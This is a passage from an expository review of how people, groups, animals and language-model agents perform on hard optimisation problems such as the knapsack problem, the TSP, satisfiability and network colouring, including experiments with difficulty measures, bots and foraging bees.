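An instance's *Sahni-k* is the smallest k for which this method finds the optimum. In the example, forcing in one of the lighter items leaves room for a weight of 5. The heavy item no longer fits, so the greedy step adds the other light one and reaches 14, which gives the instance a Sahni-k of 1. The work rises quickly with k. With 12 items, there is one way to start when k = 0 and 495 when k = 4.

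The eight instances had Sahni-k values from 0 to 4, and people solved fewer of them as the value rose. An earlier experiment with 124 people used the same eight instances and found the same pattern. The agreement is good evidence that different people find the same instances hard, but weaker evidence that Sahni-k is what makes them hard. A later experiment at the University of Melbourne, where Murawski worked, used 18 instances with six items each and also found that people succeeded less often at higher values.

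The measure may work because of how people choose items. They tended to start with the items that had the most value per unit of weight, as the greedy heuristic does, and they seldom removed items they had added early. Their final result therefore depended heavily on their first full knapsack. On instances with a high Sahni-k, people who replaced several items at once did better.

Participants also seemed not to know when they had found the optimum. Of those who found it on their first attempt at an instance, 31 per cent missed it on the second. Some may have forgotten what they had packed, but the optimum is also hard to recognise, because a knapsack's total value doesn't show whether a higher value is possible.

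The best result among the 20 participants would be a much higher human baseline than a typical participant's result, and it would equal the optimum on all eight instances. One participant typically visited 3.6 per cent of the possible packings, but the 20 together visited 42 per cent, and at least one of them found the optimum quickly on every instance.

### More effort, slightly worse packing

Murawski and Bossaerts found that people made their gains early, then spent most of their time searching without improvement. More time spent searching the same way would probably not have helped much.

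Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, tested this another way, by giving people stimulants. Over four sessions at least a week apart, forty volunteers took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo, one per session. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. The volunteers then worked on the same eight knapsack instances as in 2016.

Methylphenidate made people spend about 29 seconds longer on an instance and dextroamphetamine about 19 seconds longer, and both led to six or seven extra moves. Modafinil's effects on time and moves were too small to distinguish from chance. But the drugs had no clear effect on the chance of finding the optimum, and the value of the knapsacks fell by about 0.3 per cent of the best value. The average gain per move fell under all three drugs, and people's first full knapsacks shared fewer items with the best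 one. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the drugs made people try harder but less systematically.

People who gained more than average per move on the placebo tended to gain less than average on methylphenidate, and vice versa. A drug that motivates people can therefore change who sets the top human score, even if it barely affects the average.

Over all sessions, people solved 50 per cent of the instances, compared with 37 per cent in 2016 on the same instances with the same time limit. The later group may have had more practice because of the repeated sessions, but they were also different people. Sahni-k again predicted success, and each extra point cut the odds of finding the optimum by about 43 per cent. Someone with a 50 per cent chance on one instance would have a 36 per cent chance on an instance one point higher.

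### Where the hard instances cluster

Sahni-k applies only to knapsack problems, but computer scientists have found a more general source of difficulty in how tightly an instance's requirements constrain its solution. This is clearest in the satisfiability problem.

For example, a host must decide whether to invite Ann and whether to invite Bob. Each choice is a true-or-false variable. At least one guest must come, at least one must stay away, and Ann won't come without Bob. The only solution is to invite Bob alone. If Bob also refuses to come without Ann, there is no solution.

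In 3SAT, the version that researchers usually study, each condition involves three variables, and a random setting has a 7/8 chance of meeting it, as in MAX-3SAT. With N variables and M random conditions, the average number of solutions is

2^N × (7/8)^M.

For five variables, this gives:

| Conditions | Conditions per variable | Average number of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8.4 |
| 24 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
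| 35 | 7 | 0.3 |

Nearly all random instances with 10 conditions have a solution, about half of those with 24 do, and most of those with 35 don't. The change becomes more abrupt as the number of variables grows. In very large random instances, almost all have a solution below about 4.27 conditions per variable, and almost none do above it. Researchers call this a *phase transition*, by analogy with water freezing at a particular temperature. (The formula alone would put the switch at 5.19, because a few instances with a great many solutions pull up the average.)

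Instances near the threshold take algorithms the longest on average. With few conditions, a search soon finds one of the many solutions. With many conditions, contradictions appear early and the search can stop. Near the threshold, a search can keep extending a partial setting for a long time before it fails.

Other NP-hard problems have similar thresholds when they are posed as yes-or-no questions. The TSP then asks whether a tour of at most a given length exists, and on large random maps the answer switches at about the typical length of the shortest tour. The knapsack problem asks whether some packing reaches a target value. Its threshold depends on the target as a share of the total value of all the items, and on the weight limit as a share of their total weight.

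### Testing people near the threshold

The Melbourne group used these thresholds to predict how well people would do on all three problems. Half the instances of each problem were near the threshold. The rest were either so loosely constrained that the answer was almost certainly yes or so tightly constrained that it was almost certainly no.

| Problem | People analysed | Instances | Time limit | Average accuracy | Odds of a correct answer near the threshold |
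|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, 6 items | 20 | 72 | 25 s | 83% | about 4 times lower |
| TSP, 20 cities | 22 | 72 | 40 s | 85% | about 8 times lower |
| 3SAT, 5 variables | 22 | 64 | 110 s | 87% | about 5 times lower |

On the knapsack instances, where guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy, people scored 75 per cent near the threshold and over 90 per cent on either side of it. In the other two experiments, people could move on when they were ready. Near the threshold they took about 5 seconds longer on the TSP and 16 seconds longer on 3SAT, but still made more mistakes. In *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity* (2024), accuracy on the yes-or-no knapsack task averaged 78 per cent and ranged from 48 to 95 per cent across individuals.

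The distance from the threshold describes a whole group of random instances. For a single instance, the Melbourne group measured how far the target was from the best achievable result. In the knapsack version,

instance complexity = |target − best value| / total value of all items.

The name is slightly confusing because a lower number means a harder instance. In the three-item example, the best value is 14 and the total is 24. A target of 13 scores 1/24 ≈ 0.04, and a target of 20 scores 6/24 = 0.25. This measure accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in accuracy between TSP instances, 47 per cent for knapsack and only 17 per cent for 3SAT. It works poorly for 3SAT partly because every instance with a solution scores zero.

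The group takes the similar results on different tasks as a sign that difficulty lies partly in the instances, whatever method or machine is used to solve them. But targets near the best achievable value are also hard for a simpler reason, which is that a rough estimate can't settle them. Someone who estimates that the best knapsack is worth about 14, give or take 2, will correctly reject a target of 20 but will often be wrong about a target of 15, and so would show the same pattern without searching through any packings.

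The researchers have a partial answer. People who used only the greedy heuristic would never say yes to an impossible target, because the heuristic can't produce a packing that doesn't exist. But participants did make this mistake, and made it more often near the threshold. This rules out the possibility that they all applied the greedy heuristic perfectly, but they could still have used it and sometimes guessed or added incorrectly.

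Better evidence comes from a task in which the same 20 people had to find the best packing themselves, which they could not do by roughly estimating its value. They found it 97 per cent of the time on easy instances and 77 per cent on instances near the threshold, where they also took about ten seconds longer. Only six of the 18 instances were easy, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Guards in a gallery

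*Human Performance on Hard Non-Euclidean Graph Problems* (Carruthers, Masson and Stege, 2012) presented vertex cover as placing as few guards as possible in an art gallery. The points of the network are guard posts, the links are corridors, and every corridor needs a guard at at least one end.

The vertex cover example has five posts, A to E. Corridors join D to each of the other posts, and C to B and E. Guards at C and D cover every corridor, which a single guard can't do.

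Computer programs simplify such networks with rules that always preserve at least one best solution. If a corridor leads to a dead end, putting the guard at the other end is safe, since that guard watches the same corridor and perhaps others. In the example, A is a dead end, so D gets a guard. If three posts form a triangle and one of them has no other corridors, guarding the other two is safe. B, C and D form such a triangle, so applying this rule once solves the whole example.

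Fourteen students solved 24 drawings of six networks, each with 8 to 28 points and drawn in four layouts. They had no training, but their first moves often agreed with the rules. On the two networks with dead ends, 103 of 106 first moves agreed with the dead-end rule. First moves agreed with the triangle rule more often than chance on three of the four networks where it applied, but not on the largest.

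The dead-end result is less impressive than it looks because one of the two networks consisted of eight dead ends and the eight posts next to them. In that network, any student who didn't put the first guard at a dead end was following the rule. But many students said afterwards that they had noticed that posts next to dead ends were good choices, which is some evidence that they understood why.

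The students did better on untidy drawings than on tidy, symmetrical ones, the opposite of what Carruthers and colleagues expected. Crossed links made no clear difference. The layout of a network carries no information about its solution, so a neat drawing may encourage people to look for patterns that don't matter. The researchers discarded 12 per cent of the answers, mostly because the answers left a corridor unguarded or were impossible to interpret.

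They found no link between the size of a network and the percentage of extra guards. But the percentages are very coarse. One extra guard is an error of 33 per cent on the smallest network, which needs three guards, and 6 per cent on the largest, which needs 16. People could therefore make many more mistakes on large networks without raising the percentage.

Carruthers, Stege and Masson (2018), in *The Role of the Goal in Solving Hard Computational Problems*, later asked whether people in such experiments try to optimise, and suggested that earlier studies may have underestimated what people can do. The same doubt applies to the knapsack results, because participants earned almost as much for a nearly optimal packing as for an optimal one.

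### Predicting which maps are hard

Researchers have proposed many measures of difficulty for the TSP too. In *Comparison of eleven measures for estimating difficulty of open-loop TSP instances*, Sengupta and Fränti (2021) compared eleven of them on open routes, which don't return to the start. Their human data came from 252 records of an outdoor orienteering game, in which players walked between 4 and 27 targets, and more than 12,000 records of a screen puzzle with up to 50 dots. The puzzle ended only when the player found the shortest route, and the screen showed the gap between the player's current route and the shortest one.

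One of the new measures starts from the shortest tree that joins all the points, which is much easier to calculate than the shortest route. It counts the tree's *branch points*, where three or more links meet. A tree without branch points is already the shortest open route. At each branch point, the route must depart from the tree.

The table shows how strongly some of the measures correlated with human and computer performance, ignoring whether the relationship was positive or negative.

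| Measure | Mistakes in the outdoor game | Time to solve the screen puzzle | Concorde's time on the screen puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of points | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Share of points on the hull | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Crossings if every pair of points is joined | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Branch points in the shortest tree | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| How often the best route skips nearer points | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

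The puzzles that took Concorde longest were broadly the ones that took people longest, mostly because of their size. The number of crossings has a correlation of 0.98 with the number of points, so the two measure almost the same thing. When Sengupta and Fränti divided the number of branch points by the number of points, the correlation with human time fell from 0.35 to 0.13. Even the best measure in the table accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation in people's times. None of the eleven measures predicted the gap in the outdoor game well, perhaps because players were busy finding their way and didn't know they were solving a TSP.

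The screen puzzle adds to the earlier results on time because its players couldn't stop at a merely good route. A straight line fits their times fairly well, but a quadratic curve seems to fit better. At 50 points, the line predicts about 67 seconds and the curve about 89. The true growth may be steeper because the analysis left out attempts longer than five minutes, which were probably more common on large puzzles.

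People generally do better on clustered maps, but Sengupta and Fränti cite an experiment in which clustered maps were harder than unstructured ones for a method modelled on ants laying trails.

### What shared difficulty implies

According to the review *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, nobody could assume that measures from computer science would predict human performance, because there is no formal description of how the brain computes. They often do predict it, which gives some support to the idea that people and algorithms share a limit. Threshold instances slow down many algorithms and are also hard for people, whether the task involves arithmetic, logic or route planning.

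How closely difficulty for people matches difficulty for computers depends on the measure and the program. On the eight knapsack instances, Bowman and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.20 between Sahni-k, which predicts human success, and the work done by a standard general-purpose solver. The solver took the fewest steps, 1,117, on an instance with a Sahni-k of 3, and took 4,133 on the instance that the greedy heuristic solves.

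A shared difficulty ranking also doesn't limit how much two solvers can differ in speed. If threshold instances take every solver ten times as long as easy ones, a person might slow down from 10 seconds to 100, and a program from one millionth of a second to ten millionths. The same instances would be hard for both, but the program would be ten million times faster on all of them.

The instances in these experiments are tiny. Six items have 64 possible subsets, five variables have 32 settings, and 12 items have 4,096 subsets. A computer can check all 4,096 in well under a thousandth of a second, while people spent almost three minutes on an attempt and usually missed the best subset. These numbers are too small for the experiments to show exponential growth slowing both people and machines. Most people could hardly begin on threshold instances large enough to be hard for a modern solver.

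More items would probably widen the machine's lead in finding exact optima. People found the best packing 83 per cent of the time with six items, and between 37 and 50 per cent of the time with 10 or 12, although the payments and time limits also differed. But the machine's lead in value could shrink. The greedy method, which packs items in order of value per unit of weight, falls short of the best packing by at most the value of the first item that doesn't fit. If a knapsack holds about 200 items of similar value, that is roughly half a per cent, and a patient person with a sorted list could get that close. The best known guarantee for vertex cover is much weaker, allowing twice as many vertices as necessary, so a machine may be able to beat people by much more on large networks than on large knapsacks.

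## Experiments with groups: colouring and consensus on networks

The people in the experiments described so far worked alone. Even the best WeChat tour of each map came from separate attempts, so one player's mistakes couldn't spoil another's tour. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave each group a single problem and divided it among the members.

Each person controls one node of a network and chooses its colour on a screen. People usually see only the colours of their own node and its neighbours, the nodes directly linked to it. They can change colour at any time but can't talk. In the *colouring* task, the group succeeds if no two neighbours have the same colour. In the *consensus* task, it succeeds if every node has the same colour.

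Consensus is trivial for a computer that controls the whole network, since it can make every node red. Colouring a network with the fewest possible colours is NP-hard in general. But if two colours are enough, the computer can easily find a colouring by giving one node a colour, its neighbours the other, their neighbours the first again, and so on.

### Colouring with 38 people

In January 2006, Kearns, Suri and Montfort had 55 students colour networks of 38 nodes in two sessions for *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks*. Players could use only the minimum number of colours and had five minutes per run. In one session, everyone earned $5 if the whole network was free of conflicts. In the other, players earned $5 if their own node had no conflicts at the end. The change in payment made no noticeable difference. The groups solved 31 of 38 runs, half of those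 within 44 seconds.

Four of the networks were rings, three of them with extra links. The other two grew by *preferential attachment*, in which each new node tends to link to nodes that already have many links. This produces a few highly connected hubs. The average times below count a failed run as 300 seconds.

| Network | Colours | Average distance between nodes, in links | Runs solved | Average time | Colour changes by a simple program |
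|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ring | 2 | 9.8 | 5 of 6 | 144 s | 378 |
| Ring with 5 extra links | 2 | 5.6 | 7 of 7 | 121 s | 687 |
| Ring with 20 extra links | 2 | 3.3 | 6 of 6 | 66 s | 8,265 |
| Ring with two "leaders" | 2 | 2.3 | 7 of 7 | 41 s | 8,797 |
| Hubs, 2 links per new node | 3 | 2.6 | 2 of 6 | 220 s | 1,744 |
| Hubs, 3 links per new node | 4 | 2.1 | 4 of 6 | 155 s | 4,703 |

The program in the last column repeatedly picks a random node that has a conflict and gives it a colour that none of its neighbours has or, if there isn't one, a random colour. On the rings, its order of difficulty is the reverse of people's. So difficulty here depends on the method as well as the network, whereas in the experiments with instances near a threshold, those instances were hard for both people and many algorithms. One likely reason for the reversal is that people paid attention to hubs. In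 the exit surveys, 39 players mentioned trying to avoid conflicts with well-connected neighbours.

A computer that sees the whole network can easily colour even the hub networks, which look like the hard cases. When each new node arrives with two links, colouring the nodes in order of arrival always works, because a new node has only two coloured neighbours and at least one of the three colours is still free. If the order is unknown, a program can repeatedly remove a node with at most two remaining links, then restore the nodes in reverse order, colouring each as it returns. For 38 nodes, this takes a few hundred steps. None of the six networks is a hard instance in the sense of complexity theory, so the groups' failures must come mainly from their members' limited views of the network and the difficulty of coordinating.

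Showing every player the colours of the whole network did not always help. Groups with this view solved the ring networks faster but failed in all four of their runs on hub networks, whereas groups with a local view solved six of eight. Kearns and colleagues suggested that the players were overloaded, or that watching distant nodes distracted them from their own.

In *From "In" to "Over"*, Dworkin and Kearns (2015) had individuals colour whole networks alone and found their performance impressive. If this also holds for networks with hubs, the problem in 2006 was probably less that people could see the whole network than that 38 of them were reacting to it at once. However, four failed runs are not much evidence.

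### When extra links help

Judd, Kearns and Vorobeychik, in *Behavioral dynamics and influence in networked coloring and consensus* (2010), gave 36 students both tasks on the same 18 networks. The basic network was a chain of six groups of six. Members of each group were all linked to each other, and a single link joined each group to the next. The researchers then moved some of the links within groups to random nodes elsewhere. Players had three minutes per run and earned $2 each if all 36 players together solved the task.

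The students solved all 18 colouring runs and 17 of the 18 consensus runs. As more links became random, consensus got faster and colouring got slower.

The number of solutions may explain much of this. Players had nine colours for consensus, so there were nine solutions, and all 36 people had to settle on the same one. Tight groups tended to agree on a colour internally, then keep it even when neighbouring groups had chosen another. Random links helped to break these stalemates.

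The basic chain can be coloured with six colours in about 5.6 × 10¹⁶ ways (720 × 600⁵). The first group can arrange its colours in 6! = 720 ways. Each later group has only 600, because the node that joins it to the previous group must differ in colour from that group's joining node. Each group can therefore choose its colours almost independently, until random links to other groups constrain it.

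This also suggests why extra links made colouring easier in 2006. A two-colour ring has two solutions, which differ only in having the colours swapped, so the players effectively had to agree on which to use.

Consensus is harder to judge when people want different outcomes. In *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks* (2009), Kearns, Judd and colleagues gave 36 students one minute to agree on red or blue. The students earned money only if they all agreed, but some earned more for red and others for blue. They reached agreement in 55 of 81 runs. Hubs helped this time. When two equal camps had opposite preferences, groups agreed in 20 of 27 runs on networks with hubs and in 11 of 27 on random ones.

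In another 27 runs, only the 6, 9 or 14 best-connected people preferred red. The groups agreed in 24 of these runs, always on red. If six people earn $1.25 for red and $0.75 for blue, and the other 30 earn the reverse, agreeing on red pays the group $30 in total, while agreeing on blue would pay $42. A group can therefore solve the coordination problem and still earn 29 per cent less than the best possible total, which the success rate alone would not show.

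### Why a little randomness helps

A group can get stuck even if everyone plays sensibly. Suppose six players in a ring have chosen red, blue, red, red, blue, red. Players 3 and 4 clash, and so do players 6 and 1, who are also neighbours. Player 3 has one blue neighbour and one red, so either colour causes one clash. The same is true of players 1, 4 and 6. Nobody can do better by switching alone, so players who switch only when it helps them will never change colour.

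Now suppose player 3 arbitrarily switches to blue. The clash moves to players 2 and 3. If player 2 then arbitrarily switches to red, player 1 has a red neighbour on each side. Player 1 turns blue, which removes both remaining clashes. A few arbitrary moves can therefore help the group, but too many would create new clashes faster than the players could remove the old ones.

People seem to know this. In the 2006 experiment, players who had no conflict created one on purpose 181 times, and many said afterwards that they were trying to get the group out of a dead end. Simulated annealing, a heuristic, does the same by sometimes accepting a worse solution to reach a better one later.

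In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) tested whether simple programs could supply the randomness. They recruited 4,000 people online for 230 groups, each on its own hub network with 20 nodes and three colours. In 30 groups, people controlled every node. In most of the others, bots controlled three nodes without the players' knowledge. Players received $2 plus a bonus of up to $3 that depended on how fast their group finished, with no bonus if it took more than five minutes.

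The bots saw only their neighbours' colours. Every 1.5 seconds, a bot switched to the colour least common among its neighbours, unless its own colour was already among the least common. Some bots ignored this rule 10 or 30 per cent of the time and picked one of the three colours at random. A third of random picks leave the colour unchanged, so three bots together made a random change about every 7.5 seconds at the 10 per cent setting and about every 2.5 seconds at 30 per cent. The researchers placed the bots at the best-connected nodes, the least-connected ones or random ones. With three levels of randomness (0, 10 and 30 per cent), this gave nine combinations.

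Only one combination clearly helped, namely 10 per cent noise at the best-connected nodes.

| | People only | With three central bots, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that finished in time | 20 of 30 | 17 of 20 |
| Median time | 232.4 s | 103.1 s |

The median time fell by 55.6 per cent. The difference in the number of groups that finished could easily be due to chance, but the difference in time is less likely to be (P = 0.015). However, this was one of nine comparisons, and if the bots had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one result this strong would appear about 13 per cent of the time. An overall test did find differences between the conditions, and 20 further groups whose players knew which nodes were bots took about as long as groups whose players didn't. The effect is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain.

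The details fit the explanation from the ring. Central bots with no noise reduced the number of conflicts, but the conflicts that nobody could resolve alone lasted longer. Bots with 30 per cent noise shortened those conflicts but created more conflicts overall. Bots with 10 per cent noise reduced both the number of conflicts and the length of those that nobody could resolve alone, even on links between two people with no bot next to them. The bots helped most on networks with few solutions.

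In other groups, Shirado and Christakis fixed three central nodes at colours from a known solution. These groups did about as well as those whose bots had 10 per cent noise, which the researchers took to mean that the noisy bots were equally effective. But with 20 groups in each condition, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

*Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* reports that simple agents can solve network colouring problems without any people in the group, provided they behave randomly enough to escape dead ends but not so randomly that they never settle.

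### Language models as the nodes

In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) put a copy of a language model at each node. The copies sent text messages to their neighbours for a fixed number of rounds, then each announced its choice. The main test used ten models on 27 networks of 4, 8 or 16 nodes and counted a run as solved only if every node was right.

| Model | Colouring solved | Consensus solved |
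|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 22% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5% | 99% |

The colouring task was easier than the human one in that the agents had one more colour than the largest number of neighbours any node had. An agent could therefore always find a free colour, whatever its neighbours chose, and the group could have solved every network by taking turns. Grötschla and colleagues found that agents often agreed on a strategy too late or never told their neighbours which one they were following. Agents also tended to believe what neighbours told them, even when it was wrong.

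The comparison does not show that people coordinate better, because the agents worked under different rules and people might do badly under them too. The students in 2006 had up to five minutes to watch their neighbours' colours and change their own, and the run ended as soon as the whole network was valid. In the colouring task, the agents had four to six rounds of messages and then had to commit simultaneously, without seeing one another's final choices.

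Larger groups did much worse. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a weaker model, solved almost nothing with 100 agents. Part of such a decline comes from all-or-nothing scoring, because a larger group has more chances to make a mistake, just as a person does on a larger TSP map. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by counting the remaining conflicts.

In *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a harder version in which 16 agents had only three colours. Without guidance, groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents typically ended with about three more conflicts than the best possible colouring. Giving them pseudocode for parts of a simple algorithm reduced the excess to about two, but giving them the whole algorithm helped less.

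Conventional programs solved every network when there were plenty of colours, but sometimes failed with three colours and the same number of rounds as the language models. Under those limits, some Gemini groups beat a program that would have found the best colouring given time to finish. Limited communication can therefore hold back conventional programs as well as language models.

These two studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. How the agents communicate may also matter as much as the model. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) reruns the AgentsNet tasks with the same models in sequential, hierarchical and centralised arrangements, and concludes that performance depends on the arrangement as well as the model.

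*Does communication help people coordinate?* (Vorobeychik, Joveski and Yu, 2017) found that groups solved about as many consensus games when players could message their neighbours as when they could not, probably because players could already see their neighbours' choices. Letting players message the whole network helped considerably.

### Comparing groups of people with groups of machines

A machine doesn't have to divide the problem. One program that sees the whole network could colour any of the networks in the 2006 study in well under a millisecond. Comparing it with 38 people who each see a few nodes would mostly measure how much dividing the work hurts performance, rather than how well people solve colouring problems. The comparison is still useful when people would have to divide the work, as in a large organisation.

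Sometimes machines must divide the work too, because the information is private or the nodes are far apart, and then the speed of communication matters a great deal. The simple program in the 2006 study needed 8,797 colour changes to solve the ring with two leaders, which people solved in 41 seconds on average. At a million changes a second, the program would finish in less than a hundredth of a second. If it made one change at a time and each took a tenth of a second to reach the neighbours, it would need almost 15 minutes. The program's advantage in the first case comes from its speed, since its method is inefficient.

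A fair test would give people and machines the same networks, the same view of them, the same number of colours and the same stopping rule. It would also report results for equal time and for equal numbers of moves. None of the experiments above compared people with language models in this way.

The human baseline for a group also depends on how its members interact. Shirado and Christakis more than halved the median time to a solution by replacing three people with far less intelligent programs. Making each person or machine in a group more capable may therefore improve the group's result less than changing a few members' behaviour or the links between them.

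## Animals visiting many food sites

Monkeys, birds and insects often visit several food sites on one trip, and a shorter route saves them time and energy. An animal that has to return to its nest faces the TSP, and one that can finish anywhere faces the open version, which is just as hard in general. Biologists have measured how close animals come to the shortest route, usually with four to ten sites.

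In an early experiment in 1973, Menzel carried young chimpanzees around while hiding fruit at 18 places. According to a grant summary on Grantome, he took one animal at a time from a group of six and hid the food in a one-acre field. Gallistel and Cramer (1996), in *Computations on Metric Maps in Mammals*, report that the chimpanzees then collected fruit from as many as 18 places in one quick trip, in an order unrelated to Menzel's. The routes looked short, but Menzel didn't calculate the shortest ones. Howard and Fragaszy (2014), in *Multi‐Step Routes of Capuchin Monkeys in a Laser Pointer Traveling Salesman Task*, explain that when Janson compared the routes with simple models in 2013, they were longer on average than those of an animal that always goes to the nearest remaining site. The chimpanzees had impressive memories, but the experiment is not evidence that they planned their routes.

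Howard and Fragaszy also describe tests on rats and pigeons. The rats' routes resembled those of the nearest-site rule. The pigeons pecked three to five points on a screen, one after another, and their routes were shorter than random ones but longer than the rule's. People who clicked on the points with a mouse found shorter routes than the rule did, but not the shortest possible. When the researchers accepted only the shortest 66 per cent of possible routes, the pigeons improved to about the level of the rule. The pigeons could therefore do better than their first results showed, and people can probably do better than the WeChat tours show.

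### Rules that look like planning

An animal can follow the nearest-site rule without planning more than one step ahead. According to Gallistel and Cramer, the rule finds the shortest route in most cases when there are six sites or fewer, and its route is rarely more than 25 per cent longer than the shortest. Following the convex hull or heading for the largest cluster can also produce short routes, as it can for people. A short route is therefore evidence of planning only on a layout where these simple rules produce longer routes.

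In *Vervet monkeys use paths consistent with context‐specific spatial movement heuristics*, Teichroeb (2015) used a layout of six feeding platforms on which the rules often lead to different routes. From platform 4, for example, the hull route is 28.7 m long, the cluster route 32.4 m and the nearest-site route 36.3 m. The order of a monkey's visits can show which rule it might be following. But the hull route from platform 4 is also the shortest, so a monkey that takes it could be following the hull rule or planning its route.

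### Vervet monkeys

Cramer and Gallistel's 1997 experiment on captive vervets is the best-known evidence for planning. Four monkeys collected hidden grapes from the corners of a diamond, starting at one of the two corners that were farthest apart. If a monkey doesn't need to return to the start, the shortest route zigzags between the two close corners on its way to the far one. If it has to return for another grape, going around the outside is shorter, at 13.63 m instead of 15.42 m. The monkeys went around the outside on 20 of the 26 trips when they returned to the start. Gallistel and Cramer concluded that the monkeys looked at least three stops ahead.

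Janson disputed this because the monkeys were just as likely to return to the start when there was no food there. Their route may also have led them to return. A monkey that goes around the outside finishes at a corner close to the start, while one that zigzags finishes at the far end, so the first is more likely to go back even if it hadn't planned to.

In another test, the monkeys started between a group of four grapes and a group of two, and went to the larger group first in all 43 trials. Minimising distance can't explain this, since a route has the same length in both directions. Gallistel and Cramer again inferred that the monkeys looked three stops ahead, but a simple attraction to larger groups could also explain this choice.

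In Teichroeb's experiment, wild vervets in Uganda visited platforms that each held a slice of banana. Eight monkeys made 276 complete trips alone, and two males made 254 of these. The eight monkeys took the shortest route from their starting platform on 110 trips (40 per cent). The two males' routes were on average 14 and 6 per cent longer than the shortest route.

All but three of the 110 shortest routes also followed the hull. Two equally short routes started from platform 5, and only one of them followed the hull. The monkeys took that one on 52 per cent of their trips from there and the other on 2 per cent. Teichroeb took this as a sign that they used the hull rule. But the route they favoured also went to the nearest platform first, so monkeys that wanted their next piece of banana sooner would have made the same choice.

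Teichroeb and Smeltzer (2018), in *Vervet monkey (Chlorocebus pygerythrus) behavior in a multi-destination route*, then arranged the six platforms in a Z to distinguish the rules better. From platform 1, at one end of the Z, platform 3 is 3.9 m away and platform 2 is 4 m away. A monkey that starts at platform 1 and follows the nearest-site rule goes to platform 3 first and travels 21.49 m in total. Visiting the platforms in order along the Z takes 16.94 m, so following the rule to the platform that is 10 cm closer makes the route 27 per cent longer.

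Seventeen vervet monkeys made 615 complete trips alone. They took the shortest route on 26 per cent of these trips, the nearest-site route on 55 per cent and a hull route on under 2 per cent. The rarity of hull routes is evidence against the idea that vervets generally follow the hull.

The monkeys used the shortest route more often from starting points where the nearest-site rule wasted more distance. Teichroeb and Smeltzer took this as a sign that most vervets can plan when simple rules waste too much distance. But the rule wasted the most distance from the two ends of the Z, where the monkeys probably couldn't tell 3.9 m from 4 m. A monkey that happens to go from platform 1 to platform 2, and then always moves to the nearest remaining platform, follows the shortest route. If the monkeys chose their first step at random, they should take the shortest route and the nearest-site route about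 equally often. From the two ends, they took the shortest route 90 times and the nearest-site route 94 times.

Two monkeys did better than the rest. A male took the shortest route on 55 per cent of his trips, but he improved with practice on trips that started from the ends of the Z, so he may have learned the route. A female often took the shortest route from her early trips onward, even when she started from platforms where the nearest-site rule clearly gives a different route. She is the most likely to have planned her routes, though she made only 31 complete trips.

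### Bumblebees and hornets

Bumblebees develop *traplines*, which means they repeatedly visit food sites in the same order, as a trapper checks traps. Lihoreau, Chittka and colleagues (2011), in *Bees do not use nearest-neighbour rules for optimization of multi-location routes*, watched eight bees make 80 trips each around six artificial flowers in a flight cage. Each flower held a sixth of what a bee could carry, so a bee had to visit all six to fill up. A route that always went to the nearest unvisited flower would have been 37 per cent longer than the shortest one.

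The bees used the shortest route on 21 per cent of trips and the nearest-site route on 0.3 per cent. Six of the eight used the shortest route more than any other. But they took 27 trips on average to use it for the first time. Even on the last ten trips, they flew 56 per cent farther than necessary, partly because they revisited empty flowers.

In *Radar Tracking and Motion-Sensitive Cameras on Flowers*, Lihoreau, Raine and colleagues (2012) moved the task to a field. Five flowers stood 50 m apart in a pentagon, too far apart for a bee to see one from another. The flowers could be visited in 120 possible orders, and the two shortest were the same loop in opposite directions. All seven bees settled on one of these two orders, which they first used after about 18 trips. Their flight paths were still longer than necessary. Near the end of training, five bees that the researchers tracked by radar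 flew 458 m on average, compared with 312 m for the shortest route.

On a pentagon, the nearest-site rule also gives the shortest order, but the bees broke the rule at least once on about half of the trips that covered all five flowers.

*Trapline foraging by nectar-collecting hornets* (Lacombrade, Abenis and colleagues, 2025) found similar learning in wild hornets in Japan. On a square of four flowers, where the nearest-site rule works, five hornets took the shortest route on 51 per cent of trips and ended up flying within about 2.5 per cent of the shortest distance. On a long diamond, where the rule works badly, three other hornets still flew about 17 per cent farther than the shortest distance. The samples are small, and the researchers had to estimate the nest locations.

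### How a bee could learn a short route

In the radar study, Lihoreau and colleagues proposed a model of this learning. Reynolds, Lihoreau and Chittka (2013), in *A Simple Iterative Model Accurately Captures Complex Trapline Formation by Bumblebees*, refined it. The model works as follows:

1. At each stop, the bee picks its next destination at random, with nearer flowers more likely.
2. At the end of the trip, it adds up the straight-line distances between its stops.
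3. If it visited every flower, it compares this total with its shortest complete trip so far.
4. If the new trip is no longer than the old best, the bee multiplies the probability of every leg it used by a fixed factor, such as 2. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. It starts the next trip with the new probabilities.

In the pentagon, each flower has two others 50 m away and two 81 m away. In the 2013 version, the initial probability of flying to a flower is inversely proportional to the square of its distance. If we ignore flights home, a bee has a 36 per cent chance of going to each near flower and 14 per cent for each far one. If a successful trip strengthens the leg to one near flower, the probability of choosing it rises from 36 to 53 per cent. A second successful trip raises it to 69 per cent, and a third to 82 per cent. The bee therefore soon uses mostly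 good legs, but still sometimes tries others.

The bee only needs probabilities for the legs between sites, not a list of possible routes. With five flowers and a nest, there are 30 legs, counting each direction separately. With ten flowers, there are 110 legs but 3.6 million possible orders. The method is also much faster than changing the order at random and keeping improvements, which would take about 100 trips to find the best order in the pentagon.

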